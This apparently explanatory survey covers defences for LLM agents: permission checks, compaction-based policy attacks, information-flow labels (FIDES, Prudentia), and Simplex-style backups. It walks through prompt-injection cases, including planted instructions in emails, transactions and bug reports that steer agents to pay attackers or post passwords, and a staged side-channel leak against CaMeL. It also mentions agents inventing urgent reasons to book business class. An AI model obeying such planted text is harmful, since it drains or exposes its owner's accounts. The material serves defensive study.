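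Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A trained classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

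This is a company's study of its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. According to the same announcement, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may review more carefully when requests are rare and easy to understand. If so, an owner who confirms ten payments a month should do better than a programmer who confirms a hundred commands a day.

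People who tire of approving tool calls also weaken the permission policy. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

### Permissions after the history is shortened

OpenClaw lost its approval rule when compaction shortened the model's history. The eight rules above would survive, because the check stores them outside the history. A policy that a model derives from the user's request may not, because the model usually looks for the request in the latest user message.

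In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the product inserted the model-written summary as a user message, so a policy writer that looked for the user's request found the summary instead. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about the month's spending, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy allows it.

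Progent normally writes one policy per session, and a later summary cannot replace that policy. But a policy written for the first request often blocks the second. In a test of two-request sessions, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a single policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues used per-request policies in their other tests.

The most worrying result involved no planted instruction. The user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked about a notice, which listed a different one as ordinary data. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or in 59% of cases when a stronger model wrote them. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed that payment.

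In a related test, leading models flagged the attacker's details in 219 of the 220 summaries that included those details from a planted instruction, but they rarely flagged an account number presented as ordinary data. Better summaries cannot fully solve this. Fei and colleagues prove that a system that sees only the text cannot reject a forged notice more often than a real one that looks exactly the same.

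They address this by giving the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent continues from the summary, while the policy writer receives the user's own messages, which the system authenticates on arrival and preserves word for word through compaction. If any message is missing or altered, the policy allows nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, seven of the attacker's actions went through without this change and none with it. Fei and colleagues report that OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex's action reviewer in October 2026, so that it no longer treats summaries as the user's words. When they rewrote a saved summary to request a payment to the attacker, the older version approved 5 of 33 calls and the newer version approved none. The simpler method can still fail if the agent can edit the files where the product stores old messages.

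### Sandboxes and permission rules in products

A permission check works best when a tool does one thing and its arguments show what that is, as with a payment tool. It works less well for a shell. If the model uses a shell to run a script called tidy.py, the arguments include the script's name but don't show whether it sorts files or uploads them.

A sandbox helps here because it limits file access and network connections while the program runs, regardless of how the command looked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's built-in sandbox as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A sandbox does not replace the permission check, since it cannot distinguish a correct payee from a wrong one. It can support the check by blocking other routes to the bank, which helps meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every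 access.

Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used a classifier in place of most requests for approval. The user's written permission rules still run first, but Claude Code ignores any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the classifier. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier's instructions also list "hard denies", which are actions it should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. Unlike fixed rules, these depend on the classifier's judgement, since it has to recognise that a command would send a secret out.

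Progent can be added to a finished agent as a separate program that passes calls on to the tools. Shi and colleagues found that attacks then succeeded only about 1% of the time, although Anderson had warned that security added to a finished system would probably fail. But calls to tools built into the agent never reach the separate program, so a developer has to change a few lines of the agent's own code to cover them.

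### The cost in legitimate tasks

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it sees new information. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which all 60 tasks require this. The tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and are paired with attacks in 560 combinations. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and require the agent to follow some harmless instructions from outsiders, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

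Progent stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDyn, but it also blocked most of the legitimate tasks. The table gives task completion rates without an attack, except for Narisetty and colleagues' study, which measured them during attacks.

| Study | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with Progent | Completed tasks, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
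| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 6.7% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% and 1.6% | 51.7% and 25.0% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11.9% and 0% | 60.0% and 13.3% |

Li and colleagues explain that the policy writer makes more mistakes when it has more tools to consider, and that they accumulate over a long task until Progent blocks almost everything useful. Some of the low attack rates may therefore come from agents that could do very little. Another defence in the same test let no attacks through and completed no tasks. The benchmark also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so some blocked tasks might have succeeded with a real user. Progent also increased the number of model calls per task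 about 15-fold in Narisetty and colleagues' study.

The models in the table are old as of late 2026, and newer ones resist planted instructions much better. In a test without permission checks that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. But the attackers had developed these attacks against an earlier Claude model, so the test does not show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the new ones.

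A looser policy can block less work. Du and colleagues' system blocks a call outright if it breaks a limit from the user's request or uses a tool that similar tasks do not need. If the agent is just making an unusual number of calls, the system prompts it to reconsider. Du and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDyn succeeded at most 1.4% of the time while task completion stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the system reduced the attack success rate only from 38.7% to 16.5%.

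The email assistant's payment and deletion rules should prevent far fewer legitimate tasks from being completed than Progent did on AgentDyn, because they are the same for every task and no model has to predict which tools the assistant will need. The requirement about strangers' text is harder to enforce without blocking legitimate tasks, because the actions it should permit depend on what the owner has asked for.

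## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

In information-flow control, a program labels each piece of data when it enters the agent, works out labels for everything the agent derives from it, and compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. The labels can show whether an account number came from the owner's address book or from a stranger's email. A permission check based only on the tool call would miss this difference. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s for ordinary programs, which are much easier to track than a language model.

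### Two labels and a rule for combining them

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an integrity label records which sources influenced a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may observe it. The simplest integrity label has two values, trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers.

Data derived from several sources takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. This combination is called the join and written ⊔:

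trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The names come from an example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* that involves no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not authorised to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the assistant has read both emails, only Alex may read anything it writes, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the combined list of readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could reply.

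The rule is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. If the model reads 40 emails and writes one sentence, the sentence gets the combined label of all 40, even if its content came from only one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes more precise tracking through a language model as an open problem. A major advantage of the rule is that the model cannot remove a label by paraphrasing or translating the text.

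### One tracker for two requirements

In the email assistant's design matrix, the ban on leaking private mail depends on the confidentiality label, and the ban on letting strangers' text trigger actions depends on the integrity label. One program can keep both labels while leaving them independent. For example, the designer can allow another person to read an email without changing whether the email counts as trusted.

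Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how the confidentiality and integrity labels stop different attacks. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and a stranger's report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The report is labeled untrusted and public. If the model is fooled and reads the file, the agent's history becomes untrusted and private. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the confidentiality label blocks the post. If the hidden instruction had been to overwrite a file, the integrity label would have blocked it, because the file-writing tool rejects calls that untrusted text may have influenced.

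In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a form of this independence for a small programming language for writing agents. The proof checker Lean verified the proof. Programs in the language can endorse data, which means relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. The theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets, whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies. It requires only that the trust and secrecy labels are separate, so that changing one does not change the other.

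The two requirements are not fully independent in practice. A bug that made the tracker lose labels would break both at once. A policy can also use both labels to decide whether to allow a single call, as the best-known system of this kind does whenever it sends an email.

### How FIDES carries out a task

That system is FIDES, developed at Microsoft and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to solve a problem that arises when a simple agent uses labels. When an untrusted email enters the history, the whole history becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call the model requests afterwards. After reading one stranger's email, an assistant could make no more payments until the task ended.

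FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the main model. When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label on each part with the label on the history. If a part would make the history more restricted, the program stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can put that name in a later tool call, for example to forward an email it has not read. The program then replaces the name with the stored contents, which keep their original label.

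Summarising an email is harder, because some model has to read it. The main model sends its question and the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels on everything used to produce it.

Sometimes the main model needs an answer before it can choose the next step. For example, the owner may ask it to add a meeting to the calendar if one of three new emails requests one. The main model sends the question to the quarantined model, and the program restricts the output to yes or no. FIDES can include this format in the label. A policy may then let the main model read the answer and still act, because a stranger who controls a yes or no controls only one bit of information. A choice from a list of eight options would carry three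 bits, and free text has no such limit. The stranger can still choose the answer, which is enough to add an unwanted meeting.

The main model may also open a variable and read the contents itself. The history then takes on their label.

Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, name the two basic policies:

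- Trusted action: allow the call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted history. The policy can also require trusted arguments.
- Permitted flow: allow a call that sends data only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

In the tests of FIDES, payments and deletions had to satisfy the trusted action policy, while an email had to satisfy either that policy or the one restricting who may read the data. Emails had this alternative because an owner may want to send a private letter to a new accountant who is not yet on the letter's list of readers. If no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send it, FIDES allows the email on the assumption that the owner intended it. If a stranger's text is wrongly labeled as trusted, the assistant can therefore leak private mail even though every confidentiality label is correct.

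### A malicious email, label by label

Suppose the owner tells the email assistant to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to the accountant. Each email has a different sender, and none is from the accountant. One is from a stranger and contains an instruction to send last month's bank statement to the stranger's address. With FIDES, the labels change as follows.

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the main model's history | Decision |
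|---|---|---|---|
| The owner makes the request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read | None needed |
| The assistant fetches the emails | Untrusted, each readable by its sender and the owner | Unchanged, because the emails go into variables | Allowed, because fetching mail is harmless |
| The quarantined model writes the summary | Untrusted, only the owner may read | Unchanged, because the summary goes into a variable | Allowed, because this model has no tools |
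| The assistant sends the summary to the accountant | Untrusted, only the owner may read | Trusted, anyone may read | Allowed under trusted action |

The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making the model leave out the other two emails. The accountant is not a permitted reader, so the last step would fail the permitted flow policy, but it passes because the owner asked for it. The owner may not have thought about what the three emails contained.

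Now suppose the main model opens the emails itself. Its history becomes untrusted and readable only by the owner. The model follows the stranger's instruction, fetches the bank statement and tries to send it. FIDES blocks the call because it fails two policies: the trusted action policy, since the history is untrusted, and the permitted flow policy, since the stranger may not read the statement. FIDES would now also block the summary for the accountant, because the tracker cannot separate the owner's instructions from the stranger's once both are in the same history.

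A forged electricity bill is harder to handle. The owner asks the assistant to pay the bill, the quarantined model extracts the account number into a variable, and the main model requests the payment. The decision to pay is trusted, but the account number is not. In the tests, FIDES checked only the decision, so this payment would go through. A policy that also required trusted arguments would stop it, but would also block payment of every genuine bill that arrived by email. The owner therefore still needs to confirm the payee.

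*Kairos* (2026) describes another way to handle such values. Its monitor keeps a set of all the values the agent has received from trusted sources. A policy could then accept an account number from the owner's list of payees and refuse one that has appeared only in a stranger's email. A new supplier's first bill would still need the owner's approval.

### FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an agent with no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. When FIDES hid untrusted data but did not check any policies, 21 succeeded, because the main model sometimes opened a variable holding hidden data and followed the instructions in it. With the checks on, the benchmark counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and discounted them all, leaving none. For example, the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the agent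 requests a forbidden call, even if the check then blocks it.

The way the team assigned the labels makes the zero less impressive. AgentDojo doesn't provide labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This meant that no attack could arrive through a field mislabeled as trusted. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, which the design more or less guarantees. FIDES also doesn't try to stop attacks that only change what the assistant tells the user, such as one that makes it praise a particular hotel.

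The table gives more detail on this drawback by showing the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the benchmark's four settings. OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 84% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | 50% | 61% |

Hiding data let the agent complete some of the tasks that labels and checks alone had blocked, and a better model let it complete more. Some of the remaining failures were mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. Others will persist even with better models, because the agent has to see some data before it can choose the next action. This is true of over 40% of the tasks in the banking and Slack settings, compared with 10% or less in the travel and office settings. For example, if the owner says "pay whatever this file tells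 you to pay" and a stranger could have written the file, the policy is supposed to stop the payment.

Garby and colleagues report a similar drop in task completion in *Language-Based Agent Control*, where the agent completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without the policies and 8 with them.

### Leaks through the agent's decisions

Costa and colleagues showed that FIDES can enforce safety properties together with a condition called explicit secrecy. Take a fixed sequence of tool calls and let g be its combined effect on stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two starting states that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires

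g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

where =ₗ means that the two results look the same to an outsider. As long as the sequence of calls stays the same, nothing secret gets out. But a secret may determine which sequence the agent follows, and explicit secrecy ignores that.

Suppose the assistant reads a private letter about a job interview and, only because of the letter, emails a colleague the company's public holiday calendar. The permitted flow policy allows the email because anyone may read the calendar. But if the colleague knows that the assistant sends the calendar only after reading such a letter, the email reveals the interview. Preventing this would require enforcing noninterference, the hyperproperty under which secrets have no effect on anything outsiders see. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive, because the agent could hardly use any tool with visible effects after reading something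 private.

*SPA* (2026) goes further than FIDES by labelling decisions as well as data. In SPA the main model writes a plan, and each conditional step in the plan inherits the label of the data used in its condition. The holiday calendar would count as private, because the decision to send it depended on a private letter.

Tracking decisions correctly is harder than it sounds. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti and colleagues in which the main model writes a short program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. Suppose an attacker gets these steps into the program:

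1. Set flags A and B to true.
2. If the bank balance is over $10,000, set A to false.
3. If A is true, set B to false.
4. If B is true, email the attacker.

CaMeL marks a flag as secret when the program changes it in a step that depends on a secret. With a high balance, step 2 changes A and marks it as secret. Step 3 does nothing, so B stays true and public, and the email goes out. With a low balance, step 2 does nothing, step 3 sets B to false, and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is over $10,000, although no step sent a value marked as secret.

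One such fact may not matter much, but CaMeL reruns failed programs from a loop outside the part it tracks. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this loop to repeat the attack and learn more. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one balance among about a million possibilities.

Garby and colleagues' own language rules out this class of leak. Their main theorem is a version of noninterference that covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The one remaining gap is that a secret may still affect whether a run finishes. They built an agent in the language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of them when there was no attack, compared with 67% for CaMeL with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The stronger guarantee therefore did not have to mean completing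 fewer tasks, partly because the agent could endorse untrusted data in its plan, before it had read anything from outside.

Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan had endorsed the file in advance. Without endorsement, the tracker blocks this attack, but it also blocks the same task when nobody has tampered with the file, because a label records where the file came from, not whether its contents should be believed.

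### Prudentia and the number of interruptions

When a check fails, the program can ask the owner instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FIDES, therefore measured how often an agent needs a person's help. They then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that needs help less often.

The main model in FIDES isn't told the policies, so it may open a variable it doesn't need and be blocked several steps later from sending an email. In Prudentia, each tool's description includes the policy that applies to it, and the model keeps track of the label on its own history. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, where it explains why it needs the contents and lists the calls it expects to make next. All of this is in the prompt. The tracker and the checks are the same as in FIDES, so a model that doesn't follow the prompt will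 interrupt the owner more often but gains no extra permissions.

Prudentia also lets the model ask the owner to endorse a piece of data. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential call. If the model opens the email without asking, its history becomes untrusted and the owner has to approve all ten calls. If the owner endorses the email first, the program relabels it as trusted, and the ten calls go ahead after one interruption.

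Asking the user to endorse data interrupts them needlessly if no consequential call follows, so the model decides whether to ask. In one test, a user wanted a list of appointments and a link for resetting a password. The model reasoned that it only had to display information, so it opened the data without endorsement and finished without asking the user anything. Prudentia has no equivalent for secrets, such as a single permission to release a document. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether to share something private depends on the situation, and the owner can judge that better from the particular message.

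They use two measures. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of times a person has to step in, counted over the tasks the agent completes. The other measure is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k interventions) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes alone. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier papers made defences like FIDES look worse than they are by comparing the defences' TCR@0 with the completion rate of an undefended agent, which would need unlimited approvals to be safe. The results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 were as follows.

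| Agent | Completed alone | Completed with unlimited approvals | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks as FIDES with less than a fifth of the interventions. The advantage was smaller with o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions to FIDES's 36.8 and completed 73.2% of tasks to FIDES's 75.7%. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES, needing 23.8 interventions instead of 7.8 and finishing fewer tasks on its own. Prudentia needs a model good enough to plan around the policies. Its longer prompts and extra planning steps also make it more expensive. With GPT-4o, an office task cost about 3.9 cents, compared with 1.7 for FIDES.

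Kolluri and colleagues also tried Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Attacks diverted the undefended agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The tasks were easy for Prudentia because the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, which it could do without reading untrusted text.

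How much Prudentia gains depends on the baseline. An agent that asks before every consequential call is a fair baseline for a bank, but Claude Code has already replaced most such questions with a classifier. The figures also assume that people approve every harmless request and stop every attack, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment fell far short of that. Asking people less often may help, but each endorsement then covers more. If the email with ten jobs has an eleventh in white text on a white background, an owner who endorses the email also endorses the hidden job, which they would at least have seen if they had approved each call separately. For the email assistant, it would be sensible to keep the confirmation rule for payments and deletions whatever the labels are, so that an endorsement could not override it.

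### Where the first labels come from

The join rule determines every label except those that data has when it enters the system. Some of these initial labels are easy to assign. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, which is a safe guess even if the sender has shared the email more widely. Mail servers can also authenticate a sender's address.

Some labels depend on a developer remembering to write them. In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In that release, data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If a developer adds a web search tool and forgets the label, text from any website is trusted as much as the owner's instructions, and the checks keep passing calls without flagging a problem. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.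 Progent, by contrast, blocks any call that no rule covers. *APPA* (2026) describes a tracker that accepts unlabelled tools but blocks data whose label it cannot determine.

Even a deliberate label can be wrong for some of the data it covers. An experimental feature of GitHub's tool server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. This label is reasonable for code written by colleagues, but it also covers a customer's complaint that a colleague pasted into an issue.

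Researchers have not agreed on who should assign labels. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes requiring every tool to declare how sensitive and how trustworthy its output is. A company can believe the declarations of its own tools, but a tool from an open market could come with a false one, so someone would have to certify it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a language model drafts the labels and people correct them. Some systems leave labeling to the user, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that users can say which tools to trust. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injected instructions in it, but every later check would then rely on a classifier that can be wrong.

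Labels can also get lost in storage. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory on Monday, then retrieves it in a new session on Thursday and copies the figures into a report. If the program did not save the label with the forecast, the tracker has no record that the figures were confidential. *Kairos* deals with this by combining the labels of everything the agent has read before it writes, and attaching the result to the place it writes to. This is safe but crude, since a shopping list saved after the agent has read a stranger's email is labelled untrusted.

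The trusted base also includes the tools. FIDES and Prudentia both assume that tools work as described and that their descriptions are honest. The main model reads those descriptions as trusted text, so an attacker who could edit one could use it to attack the model without sending an email.

### Mistakes that correct labels allow

A model can do the wrong thing without any untrusted text in its history. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change the account password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, since strangers can write them, and left the dates and amounts visible. The labels were all correct and the agent broke no policy, but it changed the password because it decided that a large payment was suspicious, when it should have examined the descriptions.

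Hiding data may even encourage such guesses, because the model has less information. In another task, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift. It could not see what any payment was for, so it picked the only one dated 1 January and happened to be right.

Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. It does not catch a model that misunderstands its owner. If the owner asks the assistant to delete the drafts of a contract and it selects the signed copies instead, the request and the history are both trusted, so the label checks do not stop the deletion. The owner can catch the mistake on the confirmation screen, which lists the messages by name.

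## A simple backup that takes over from a complex controller

When a permission check blocks a payment, the email assistant can simply not pay. But if a safety component rejects a steering command from a faulty autopilot in a fast-moving car, something else has to steer. Engineers who build aircraft and robots therefore often pair a complex controller with a simple one that can take over.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A verified decision module chooses between them at every step. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

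In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. The system pairs bubble sort, which is slow but easy to verify, with a faster program that is too complicated to verify. It lets the faster program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, however bad the faster program is. A monitor that could only block wrong lists would have left the user with no list when the faster program failed.

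It may be impossible to tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct. It is easier to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, so Simplex checks that instead. If the simple controller might not recover, the decision module rejects the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated new software, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for decades. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

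### The last safe moment to brake

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can take over and keep the system safe from then on. A car driving at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, but not a recoverable one. The decision module therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable, before the system breaks any safety limit.

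Suppose a delivery vehicle is approaching a parked lorry at 20 metres per second. The simple controller only brakes, which takes 5 metres per second off the speed every second. Stopping from speed v with braking rate b takes v²/(2b), or 40 metres here. The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the gap is down to 40 metres, because it checks only every half second and the complex controller can accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared between checks. If the gap is 41 metres at one check and the complex controller stays in charge, the gap may be 30.75 metres by the next, with the vehicle doing 21 metres per second and needing 44.1 metres to stop.

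The rule has to allow for the worst the complex controller can do before the next check. With τ for the time between checks and a for the greatest acceleration, the complex controller may continue only if the gap d satisfies

d ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, the right-hand side is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres, so a gap of 60 metres passes the check. If the complex controller then accelerates as hard as it can, the next check finds a gap of 49.75 metres and a speed of 21 metres per second. The rule requires 59.15 metres at that speed, so the simple controller takes over and stops the vehicle 5.65 metres short of the lorry.

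The proof is an induction like the one for Ammann's traffic lights. The vehicle starts where it can stop in time. At each check, if the rule holds, the vehicle will still be able to stop in time at the next check. If the rule fails, the simple controller brakes at once. The proof depends on the complex controller only through a, which the engine limits, so the engineer would not have to look inside that controller even if it were a neural network or a hostile program.

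The engineer still has to get the rest right. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the vehicle needs 88.2 metres to stop from 21 metres per second, and it hits the lorry even though every component followed its rules. Faulty sensors have the same effect. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a thesis supervised by Sha, notes that an early Simplex prototype that balanced a rod on a moving cart could not have coped with a corrupt sensor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the simple controller and the decision module to run in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system under them can void it. The typed orders to stop OpenClaw had a similar weakness.

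Engineers disagree about how much of the backup they need to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that thoroughly verifies the simple controller and the switching logic before use. Another school makes no assumptions about the backup, but computes safe paths while the system runs and keeps the latest one ready to follow. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the backup. (CPS means cyber-physical systems, or software that controls machines.) In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers using this design no longer have to trust the backup, but they still have to trust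 the checker and the model of the aircraft.

### Shielding: correcting one action at a time

A shield interferes less than a Simplex backup, which usually keeps control until the danger has passed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a shield between a learning program and its environment, both during training and afterwards. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the learner's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

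Suppose the same vehicle has a gap of 52 metres. Accelerating for the next half second would require a gap of 54.35 metres, but holding a steady speed would require only 50. The rule in the previous example would hand control to the brakes. A shield would instead block acceleration, allow a steady speed, and let the learner choose again half a second later.

Engineers compute a shield in advance by treating the situation as a game between the system and its environment. They find every state from which the environment could force a violation, whatever the system did next, and the shield forbids any action that could lead to one of those states. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. The calculation needs a model of the environment, which can be rough but has to include everything the real environment might do.

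*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield for language-model agents that follow a written procedure, such as a company's rules for booking travel. In its example, an agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight under 500 kilometres, and must eventually book something. A tool call counts as safe if the agent could still finish the task within the rules after it, which is close to what "recoverable" means for a vehicle. The environment's moves in this game are the results that tools return, such as a failed booking.

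The shield also suggests a permitted next step, because agents that received only refusals could get stuck repeating blocked calls. Unshielded agents sometimes made up an urgent reason to book business class. Anand and colleagues report that small open-weight models with the shield followed procedures better than commercial models without it. The guarantee is weaker than a vehicle's. Language models translate the manual into logic and test the translation, but the tests don't prove that it captures every rule. Another language model interprets the user's request and some tool results while the agent runs, so the guarantee also depends on that model being correct.

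### Synergistic Simplex and what the safety layer may borrow

Simple safety components tend to overreact because they have little information. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to reduce this in a self-driving car. They began with an earlier design whose safety layer finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. At distance x, this layer is certain to detect anything at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. From this, engineers can calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. If the learned layer misses an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But it has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for a car parked safely to one side.

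The learned layer detects lanes, and its lane detections would be useful to the safety layer. Certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using them because a fault in the learned layer could then disable the component meant to catch it.

Bansal and colleagues worked out when the prohibition is unnecessary. They draw the car's functions as a graph, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function could spread to another. The safety layer may use the lane detector if no path of arrows runs between the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector in either direction. The car then keeps the original guarantee that a fault in the obstacle detector alone cannot make it drive unsafely.

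The link increases the risk when both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault reaches the driving plan, f₂ the chance that an obstacle fault reaches it when nothing stops the fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe plan is f₁ in the earlier design and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the link. If all three are 0.5, the chance rises from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 75% for a car with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the added risk because neither design ever guaranteed safety when lane detection fails, and a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. That is reasonable, but the earlier safety layer would have braked for some obstacles that the new one ignores.

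Borrowing from a function that feeds the obstacle detector is worse. Suppose one step cleans up sensor data for both the detector and the safety layer. A single fault in that step can make both miss a lorry, which the earlier design ruled out. With the new link, if each fault spreads with probability 0.5, the car drives unsafely in a quarter of the cases where both the cleaning step and the detector are faulty.

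A language-model agent has the same flaw if it and its policy writer both work from one summary. Fei and colleagues remove this shared dependence by giving the policy writer the user's original messages.

The independence condition is harder to satisfy in a trained system than on a diagram. In Bansal and colleagues' main experiment, one end-to-end network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same sensors. Two outputs can fail together even with no path between them if an earlier fault corrupts both. The experiment avoided this problem by assuming that the sensors worked, the lanes were correct and every obstacle stood still.

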